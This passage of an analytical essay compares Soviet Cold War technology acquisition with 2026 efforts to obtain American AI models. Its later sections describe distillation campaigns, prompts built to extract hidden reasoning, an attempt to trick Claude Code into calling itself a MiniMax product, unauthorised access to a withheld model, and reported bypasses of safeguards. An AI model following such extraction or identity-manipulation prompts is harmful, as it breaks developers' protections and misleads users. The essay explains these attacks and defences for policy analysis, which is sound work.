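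If attraction was at work, a product should have risen on the Soviet request lists when governments controlled it, compared with similar products that stayed on open sale, and fallen again when they lifted the control. Under common cause, a product's priority should have followed its military use, whether or not governments controlled it. Under channel shift, the request should have stayed the same but the collector should have changed, for example from the trade ministry to the KGB.

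Common cause and channel shift can both be true, because common cause is about why Moscow wanted a product and channel shift is about how Moscow obtained it. Attraction conflicts more directly with common cause, and the two are hard to tell apart when a technology was secret from the start.

### The collector's choice

A simple formula shows where the explanations differ. A collector should steal an item when

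p(V − A) > C

Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds and V is what the item is worth to the Soviet user. A is the value of the best substitute available legally or from Soviet industry, minus its cost. C is the cost of the attempt, including officers' time, smugglers' fees and the risk of arrest.

The formula assumes that a user whose collector fails can still use the substitute. Trying to steal the item is then worth pV + (1 − p)A − C on average, and not trying is worth A. The difference is p(V − A) − C, so attempting the theft is worthwhile when that is above zero.

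Withholding an item lowers A but doesn't change V. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Western machine is worth 100 to a Soviet factory (V) and costs 10 to buy, so A is 90 while the sale is legal. Theft would cost 15 and succeed half the time. The expected gain from stealing is 0.5 × (100 − 90) = 5, less than the cost of 15, so the ministry buys the machine. An embargo leaves V at 100 but lowers A to 40, the value of the Soviet machine that remains available. The expected gain from stealing rises to 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30, twice the cost, so theft is now worthwhile.

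With these numbers, theft is worthwhile only if the substitute is worth less than 70. The embargo would not lead to theft if a neutral country sold the factory a machine worth 75, or if the withheld machine was worth little. Better protection could also prevent the theft. If the chance of success fell to one in five, the expected gain would be only 12.

Channel shift works through A. Common cause means that V was high and Western officials knew it. Attraction in the strict sense requires that the control raised V, which is the claim that needs evidence.

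The formula treats each item separately, but the VPK had limited officers and money. It presumably had to choose among many worthwhile thefts, so an embargo on one product could have drawn collectors away from another.

### Five technologies compared

The VPK's priority codes are public for only a few requests, so the priorities in this table rest partly on what Soviet officials funded and ordered.

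| Technology | Western control | Soviet priority | Main channel | Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers | Case-by-case licences, strictest for the fastest machines | High | IBM documents, legal imports, smuggling and KGB collection | Working copies years behind IBM, but no supercomputer | Common cause, with some channel shift |
| Silicon | None before 1980, then restricted | High for chip factories, no published code | Legal purchase, then diversion | Supply continued in unknown quantities | Channel shift |
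| Chip-making tools | Many embargoed by the mid-1970s | High (B-I for the memory tester) | Front companies | New military chip factories, but continued shortages | Common cause, with some channel shift |
| Fighter radar | Classified | High | Espionage | About five years of development saved | Common cause, though attraction is possible |
| Space shuttle | Mostly public, with some protected details | High | NASA documents | A close copy that flew once | Common cause |

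The shuttle is the hardest case to explain by attraction. Moscow built a major programme around a design that NASA had largely published, so a technology did not have to be withheld to become a target. The shuttle also fits the formula well, because public reports were a good substitute for stolen ones for most of the orbiter, though probably not for the control system.

Silicon is the best evidence that restrictions shifted purchases from legal trade to diversion, because the same product was sold openly before it was restricted. But without figures for the later trade, the case shows only that some buyers turned to diversion, not whether demand stayed the same.

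For computers, the timing counts against the idea that withholding attracted espionage. Soviet engineers had settled on IBM's design years before the 1974 order, and they chose it over one that European firms were willing to supply. The supercomputer fits this argument a little less well, since Soviet leaders wanted one partly for prestige. That prestige probably came from what the machine could do and from the Americans having it, rather than from the ban.

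Chip-making tools and radar are weaker tests because there is no well-documented period when the Soviet Union could freely buy the embargoed tools, and the radar designs were always secret. Soviet officers did collect public conference papers on radar as well as classified documents, which suggests that they cared more about the radar problem than about whether the material was secret.

Moscow badly wanted all five technologies. Attraction would be easiest to see in a product that the West controlled even though it had little military value. Personal computers come fairly close. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its allies to restrict even models in common commercial use. But *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, a chapter in the National Academies' 1991 report, notes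 that communist countries could easily and legally buy computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea. The control had hardly lowered A, and Soviet buyers used the legal supply.

The totals for the whole programme also give little support to the idea that withholding technology attracted espionage. If it did, the controlled share of the most valued acquisitions should have risen when controls tightened in the early 1980s, but it apparently stayed about the same. The share should have risen somewhat even if the Soviets were seeking the same products as before, because governments had put more products under control, so the figure is probably too rough to prove much.

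By 1990 there was some evidence of the reverse shift, away from espionage. A National Academies panel found that diversion and legal purchases in third countries now accounted for most successful acquisitions. It suggested that, for dual-use goods, these methods may have become easier and cheaper as more countries made advanced products. However, Moscow had also lost much of the help it used to get from Polish, Hungarian and Czechoslovak intelligence, and the panel had no definitive evidence that Moscow was spending less on espionage.

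At the time, people who favoured tighter controls expected something like a channel shift from buying to espionage. In 1984 the Air & Space Forces Association reported that a Pentagon official expected closer allied cooperation to slow Soviet purchases of complete systems. The association added that this would presumably force Moscow to step up its espionage, which normally yielded less.

In *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis about computers in the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) makes a stronger claim for the influence of controls, arguing that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet policy. But this need not mean that withholding computers made them more desirable. A government that can no longer buy a computer may decide to design one, copy one or look for another seller without wanting it any more than before.

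Common cause best explains what technology the Soviet Union sought, and channel shift explains much of how it acquired that technology. None of the five cases shows that a Western control made Moscow want something it had not already wanted.

### The argument over denial

Supporters of tighter controls could accept all of this and still want to withhold technology. They could see pushing Moscow into smuggling as a gain, because smuggling was slower and riskier than buying. They also thought legal trade itself was dangerous. Richard Perle told Congress that the West had supplied machinery and financing for the Kama River truck plant, whose trucks the Soviet army then used to invade Afghanistan.

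Perle's main argument was about cost. The Air & Space Forces Association reported him as saying that Soviet success with American technology had forced the United States to develop new missiles and air defences years earlier than planned, and had raised American spending on each modern tank by 400 percent.

The article also cites estimates given to Congress that Western technology had saved Moscow far more than $100 billion in military research. Soviet records suggest much less. The VPK put its savings for 1980 at about 400 million rubles, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense converted to $640 million. At that rate, saving $100 billion would have taken more than 150 years. The VPK's count was incomplete, but the omissions seem unlikely to explain so large a difference.

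Officials also disagreed about what to withhold. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments concluded that the United States should protect design and manufacturing know-how ahead of finished products. The Office of the Secretary of Defense argued in 1985 that protecting dual-use products was just as important. Most of the VPK's requests for technology appeared to be for hardware alone, and its engineers could learn from a machine even if nobody taught them how it worked.

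Lind and Mastanduno describe how both ideas broadened the controls. Know-how is harder to label as civilian or military than a product is. The Bucy report even favoured controlling computers in ordinary commercial use, because they would increase Soviet "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

The National Academies' expert panel report *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) accepted that export controls were necessary but said American policy was in danger of "overcorrecting". It found evidence that controls slowed Soviet collectors and raised the price of what they acquired, but the public evidence it cited was thin. It pointed to the 3,500 requirements that collectors had filled and the more than $1 billion that Moscow set aside for 1980, but neither figure shows what collection would have cost without controls.

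According to the National Academies, most of the benefit came from controlling a fairly narrow range of products, including advanced chip-making equipment, very fast computers, extremely precise test instruments and some aircraft components. Other controls covered a great deal of harmless trade. About 40 percent of American exports of non-military manufactured goods in 1985, or about $62 billion worth, needed a licence approved in advance. Ninety percent of applications for individual licences were for sales to non-communist countries, and only about 13 percent were for very sensitive items.

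In the panel's survey of 170 American companies, 52 percent said they had lost sales over the previous year mainly because of export controls. The true share for all exporters was probably lower, because the sample favoured industries such as electronics and aircraft, where controls mattered most, and the companies had an interest in looser rules.

Senior Western intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that espionage did the most to improve Soviet military capability, followed by diversion and then by uncontrolled technology. But export controls regulate sales, and they could not stop an engineer from selling radar documents to his neighbour. The panel concluded that successful Soviet espionage showed what Moscow wanted but did not justify changing the controls on dual-use products. By that reasoning, the theft of radar designs was not a reason to restrict ordinary computers.

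The panel recommended agreeing with other governments on a shorter list of controlled products and removing items that were too widely available to control. It thought a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that existed in small quantities, such as supercomputers. Those are the cases where p is low in the formula. But the panel believed that the diversion of Western technology would have been considerably worse without the Pentagon's efforts. It also said that nobody had the data for a full comparison of costs and benefits.

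### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union down?

Later writers disagree about whether CoCom worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that it did "for all intents and purposes", while *From CoCom to Dot-Com*, a history of computing blockades, calls its effectiveness difficult to determine. The disagreement is partly about what CoCom was for. Lind and Mastanduno argue that it clearly failed if the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but they think it plausibly helped if the aim was to keep a lead in military technology.

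Philip Hanson's 1981 study of Soviet technology imports concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was assessing a policy he had run, and he credited the controls with only part of that lead.

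The CIA was more doubtful. The former CIA economist James Noren wrote that the agency was "consistently bearish" about export controls (quoted in Merton, *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, 2025). The United States often failed to get other countries to join in, and Moscow usually found substitutes within the Soviet bloc. When it did, A stayed fairly high, and an embargo caused little delay or theft.

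In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. The Pentagon had put the gap at four to six years the year before. The CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more.

There is plenty of evidence that Soviet organisations made poor use even of the technology they could buy. Merton describes a 1975 survey that found 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copying designs by hand with tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Lind and Mastanduno think this inability to absorb and spread technology may have been the most important reason for the Soviet lag.

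A lag in technology did not always mean an equal lag in weapons. A secret American estimate, summarized in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), put Soviet computer technology five to 15 years behind. But it also found that the Soviet Union put new computer technology into working military systems six years faster than the United States, on average. Delaying a Soviet computer by five years might therefore have delayed a missile by less.

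Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence for the controls is how hard Moscow lobbied against them. The lobbying suggests that legal purchases were worth much more to the Soviet Union than the alternatives, though it does not show how many years the controls set Soviet industry back. CoCom probably delayed some Soviet projects, especially those that needed rare and expensive machines, but Soviet management seems to have caused more of the lag.

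### Records that could settle it

The best test would use the VPK's lists from before and after a change in Western controls. A historian could compare the entries for silicon in the 1979 and 1981 lists with those for a material of similar military use that stayed on open sale.

If silicon rose in priority and the other material did not, the lists would support attraction. If both priorities stayed the same but responsibility for getting silicon moved from the trade ministry to the intelligence services, the lists would support channel shift. A larger budget alone would prove little, because smuggled goods probably cost more. Lists from before 1981 would be the most useful, because they predate the controls that drew on Vetrov's papers.

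Cases where governments loosened controls would be just as valuable. If the ordinary computers covered by the looser rules of 1974 then disappeared from the KGB's assignments but remained in the trade ministry's, that would be strong evidence for channel shift.

The original requests from design bureaus might show directly that withholding a product attracted espionage. An engineer who justified a request by pointing out that the Americans had banned the product would be treating the ban as evidence of the product's value. The GKNT's files could show how often it handed a job to the intelligence services after a seller or government had refused.

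The unpublished part of the Farewell dossier may contain some of this material. The National Academies knew of no comparable unclassified source by the end of 1990. Until the Soviet lists become available, researchers could run a weaker test by matching dated entries in East Germany's SIRA database to changes in the CoCom list. The database mainly records what the Stasi received rather than what East German industry requested, but it covers periods of both looser and tighter controls.

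## What is being taken from AI developers

For AI there is no public counterpart to the VPK's request lists. Outsiders know about foreign efforts to acquire American models mostly from the companies that made the models and from the US government. Their most detailed accusations concern distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model.

A distiller sends the stronger model many prompts and keeps the replies as training examples. It never gets the weights, the numbers that make up the original model, so it gets an imitation rather than a copy. The most useful replies include the intermediate reasoning, so some developers show customers only a summary of it. Distillation is also an ordinary research technique. AI companies commonly distil other systems in legitimate work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of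 U.S. AI models*.

### The American advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

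The table gives the agencies' account of five of the six companies. The sixth, Z.AI, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

| Company | Period | American models it used | Skills it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal work, writing, answering questions, multi-step tasks |
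| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding, multi-step tasks |

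The DeepSeek entry can't be entirely right. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the 12 models to train V3 and R1, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek may have used these for later versions, or the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one entry. The error weakens the advisory's claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The claim may still be true, but most of the listed models came out too late to have helped with the original R1.

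Every model the advisory lists for the five companies in the table was available to ordinary customers somewhere. Moonshot's list even includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. Mythos, the model Anthropic has restricted most prominently, does not appear. The main obstacles for the Chinese companies were that American developers would not serve customers in China and forbade this kind of copying in their terms of use.

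The six companies got around these limits by sending requests through the developers' own programming interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers whose systems remove customer information. They also used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, much as Moscow's hired traders used dummy firms to hide where machines were going. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reports that they opened fraudulent accounts and used single accounts from many addresses. When a developer blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

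Some prompts were designed to extract reasoning that the developer had meant to hide. They asked a model to imagine and narrate how it had reached an answer it had already given. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies judged that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web notes, does not mean that the government directed them. CyberScoop reports that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice, but the advisory's wording does not go that far. Soviet collection was a state programme, whereas the advisory describes companies competing with one another under a government that probably knew and did not stop them.

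The agencies probably relied partly on the developers' own records. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A White House memo followed in April. Developers can see unusual traffic better than anyone else, but they have a commercial interest in portraying cheaper Chinese rivals as imitators.

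### Feeding distillers altered answers

The agencies advised American developers to detect suspicious accounts and prompts, share intelligence with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A distiller that trained on the altered responses would get a worse model. The CIA's plan to let Line X collect faulty products relied on a similar idea.

The Next Web objects that developers would secretly give worse answers to customers they only suspected of distilling. Honest customers who were wrongly suspected would have no way of knowing. The method may also work poorly against actual distillers, since the agencies themselves report that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

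Anthropic has tried to make its model's answers less useful for training, and described the results in a risk report of 14 August 2026. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and measurably improves a model's coding, hacking or biology skills. The "millions of exchanges" in the advisory are at least a hundred times that volume, though six companies share the total.

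The newer of Anthropic's two main defences covers the text a model writes between actions during a task. A smaller model replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. Anthropic tested the defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. These models learned much less about coding and hacking than they did from transcripts without the defences, but the results for biology were mixed. By mid-2026 the defences covered only Fable 5, and the company conceded that they were "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

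### China's reply

The Chinese foreign ministry answered the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry urged Washington not to make unfounded accusations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese embassy's spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. President Trump and Xi Jinping were due to hold talks later that month.

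The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, calling the allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry defended distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

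The point about double standards has some merit, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. But the ministry's defence of distillation in general does not address the charge that the six companies used false accounts and intermediaries to get service they were not entitled to.

### Which models developers have withheld

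Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities. The main worry was hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers. The company gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations so they could fix important software first. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

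Anthropic meant its restrictions on such models to be temporary. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said its eventual goal was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale" once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

On 7 May, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company trained the model mainly to refuse fewer security requests, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. The limits on access therefore mostly restricted who could get help with those requests, rather than who could use a more capable model.

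Anthropic moved towards a similar arrangement on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Three days later the American government issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter containing the order gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought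 the weakness minor and the order unjustified. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Later in June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers* had "no word" on Fable 5. For a short time, an official export control applied to AI models much as CoCom's had applied to computers, except that it also cut off American customers.

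Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement since. Its system card of 1 September describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, but with more permissive safeguards and available only to vetted users (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair the same way.

This makes it harder to decide what counts as a withheld model. A distiller who questions Fable 5 learns from a model with the same weights as Mythos 5, although the safeguards should block most answers about hacking and biology. The advisory accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If that is right, Moonshot imitated part of a model whose most sensitive skills Anthropic was withholding, though it did not necessarily get those skills. Moonshot may also have done this quickly, because CyberScoop dates a similar White House accusation about Fable 5 to June,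 the month Anthropic released the model and then had to switch it off.

A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have something close to Mythos 5. Much of the difference between Fable and Mythos lies in classifiers, separate programs that check requests and block some of them, and the thief could run the weights without the classifiers.

At least one model, Model 2, is entirely internal. The August risk report disclosed it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it and had not run its full set of pre-release tests on it.

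### The outsiders who used Mythos

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group combined his access with information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, and guessed where Anthropic had put the model. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

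The Next Web describes the group's chat channel as dedicated to gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models. The group was apparently interested in Mythos because the public could not have it, which fits the attraction explanation better than any of the Cold War cases does. But its members were a few enthusiasts, and their curiosity is a poor guide to what an intelligence service would do.

The August risk report describes a similar incident, also in April. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody took model weights or customer data. This may be the incident that Bloomberg described, since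 both involved contractors and a vendor's systems, but the accounts do not match in every detail.

In either case, the intruders could use Mythos until Anthropic closed the route. They could have saved its answers, but they did not have the model itself. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group had got access, China already had too. He was guessing from the number of people at the partner companies who could use the model, and he offered no evidence of a Chinese breach.

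### What is known about states

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named the restricted models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in a signed article that the journal of China's internet regulator published on 13 September 2026. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks from AI and used the two models to illustrate the second, a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence. He considered them a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

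Chen heads a foreign intelligence service, so he would presumably have a say in any attempt to steal such a model, but his article is not evidence of an attempt. He singled out the models for their ability to find software flaws, which was also Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos. That ability seems more likely to have drawn his attention than the restrictions themselves, although he might never have heard of GPT-5.5-Cyber if OpenAI had not announced it as a special model for selected users.

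The evidence that states use American models is stronger than the evidence that they steal them. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) described hacking operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. They used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were on general sale, so they needed only an account.

The best-known insider case is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors indicted in 2024 for stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Axios mentioned the indictment as background to the White House memo of April 2026. The case shows that AI developers can be robbed by an employee who already has access, as Hughes Aircraft was by William Bell. But the charges concerned technical documents about Google's AI infrastructure, not the weights of a withheld model.

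### How well developers protect their weights

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised a widely used scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who take easy opportunities. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer at level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and one at level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

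On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3, and that level 3 was itself well below what they would need against China (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

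Anthropic's August risk report makes the rating easy to believe. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the appendix on weight security, the company says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could currently stop such insiders or state attackers.

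The appendix lists ten protections. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which helps because the files are so large. Anthropic has not published the real numbers, but as an illustration, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill about a terabyte. Copying it out at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Anthropic also blacked out caveats about six of the ten protections, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

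Rosen thought stronger security could slow the development of new models, because the companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to the weights. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic expects the problem to get worse because its computing is spreading across more providers, some with weaker security, and because better models help attackers faster than defenders can adapt. It also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation close off easier ways to get its models' abilities. This forecast is the channel-shift explanation applied to AI by a developer that withholds models, but Anthropic did not cite a theft that happened this way.

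### Why silence proves little

No theft of a withheld model's weights appears to be publicly known. Anthropic reported none in its account of the April intrusion, and the American agencies accused the six companies of distillation, not of copying weights.

A successful theft could easily stay secret. The developer would still have its own copy of the weights, and an intelligence service that had copied them would gain from keeping quiet. The service could run the model on its own computers, where the developer would never see the traffic. A company that discovered a theft might not want to announce it, and a government that learned of one from an informant would have to protect the informant. Hughes did not know it was losing radar documents until a Polish source told the CIA.

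Anthropic's record shows that large failures can go unnoticed for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off its filters against biological weapons for about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors, along with the log that would have recorded the problem. The company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about. This failure involved filters rather than the protection of weights, but a theft of weights could also go unnoticed, because a skilled intruder would try to avoid leaving a log.

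The distillation campaigns are some evidence that the Chinese companies did not have the weights of the models they queried. A company that could run Claude on its own machines would not need to buy subscriptions in bulk and collect answers through intermediaries. But a state that had stolen a model for its hackers might not share it with Moonshot or Alibaba, because each additional user would make the theft harder to hide.

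## What the Soviet record implies for a withheld AI model

No foreign government's request for a withheld AI model is public, so forecasts of how a state would try to get one have to rely on older cases. In the Soviet case, Western controls changed how Moscow obtained technology much more than they changed what it wanted. By that reasoning, a state that already wants the best AI models will try harder to steal one that nobody will sell it.

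Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, gives withholding a larger role. Lohn, who studies AI and hacking at Georgetown University, testified to a congressional commission three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He argued that nobody in China could try the model, so Beijing would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

He has a point, because a foreign intelligence service can open an account to use a released model and measure its abilities itself. But Anthropic had also published a technical report on Mythos, so Beijing already knew a good deal about the model. The announcement added to the incentive to steal it as much as the restriction did.

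### From an announcement to a request

Soviet design bureaus used Western publications to write requests that named the item they wanted and its most likely source. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave much of the same information, including the model's name, its main ability and several of the companies that could use it. An intelligence service could have written a fairly precise request from the announcement on the day it came out.

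If a developer says nothing about a model, nobody can ask for it by name or judge whether its abilities justify the risk of stealing it. But when the Soviet radio ministry asked for IBM 370 documents, it also asked for information about new IBM projects, which could include products it had never heard of. A foreign service can likewise assume that every leading developer has something better than the model it sells.

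The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article that predates the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, identifies AI developers' unreleased models as the main target for theft. These models are more advanced than anything on sale, and some may help to automate AI research. A developer that says nothing about such a model therefore probably hides its particular strengths better than its existence.

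Lohn pointed to a second target, the lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws held by the companies whose models find them. A thief who copied such a list could use it at once, without the model or the chips to run it. The list would also be tiny compared with the model's weights, so limits on how fast data can leave a developer's systems would hardly slow the theft.

### The routes that stay open

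*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines distillation as a process that needs the original model's outputs, so a company that cannot get them cannot distil the model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillers can ignore all the security around the weights. Closing a model to outsiders therefore shuts off their cheapest route. A state then has to steal the weights, recruit someone with access, develop a comparable model itself, or wait until the developer or a competitor releases something as good.

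Withheld models are rarely withheld from everyone. Anthropic eventually let about 200 outside organisations use Mythos Preview, and a recruited employee at any of them could have saved its answers. One person saving 100 transcripts a day would need a little over three months to reach Anthropic's 10,000-transcript threshold for a distillation attack. That is slow, but much shorter than the three years Bell spent delivering documents from Hughes.

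Writers most often make the comparison with the KGB when they discuss recruitment. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) describes the case of Igor D'iu, a Russian whom American prosecutors charged in November 2026 with acting as an unregistered foreign agent. They allege that he followed employees of the defence software company Palantir to their homes and tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops. The FBI found a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. Durns quotes Ivana Stradner, an expert on Russian influence operations, who called this "the old KGB playbook" and said that spies go after people when they cannot easily reach the technology.

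Her explanation is a version of channel shift, but the case is poor evidence for it. The charges do not show that Russian intelligence first tried another route and failed. They also concern a software company's staff in general, not a particular model that the company had withheld. Still, the alleged methods would suit an attempt on an AI developer. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft.

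Beijing might also prefer to build its own models. Lohn told the commission that China, too, blocks American AI services, and that by late April it had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. He thought Chinese leaders feared depending on technology that a foreign government could cut off. That fear would not apply to a stolen copy, which nobody could switch off.

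### What a thief gets

Soviet engineers who had a Western chip still had to work out how to manufacture it. A model's weights are different because the file is the working product. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an earlier essay on AI security, describes a finished model as just a large file on a computer. One copy of the weights would serve the purposes of both Soviet collection programmes, because the thief could study it and also run as many copies as his computers could handle.

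The thief would still not know how to make the next model. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about the research behind it. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief might learn the company's methods by asking it. Otherwise the thief would be in much the same position as the designers of the Ryad computers, who had to wait for IBM's next machine.

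This limit may be weakening. Lohn observed that stolen designs for an advanced chip-making machine are of little use without the engineers' experience of keeping it running. But companies are now writing such experience into files for AI agents to use, and hackers can steal those files.

China is also much better at using the technology it acquires than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet failure mainly to a planned economy that gave factory managers little reason to adopt new technology. Chinese firms face competition at home and abroad, and have turned foreign technology into world-leading solar and battery industries. The East German data also suggest that China can make better use of stolen technology, since stolen information helped most in industries already close to the Western level.

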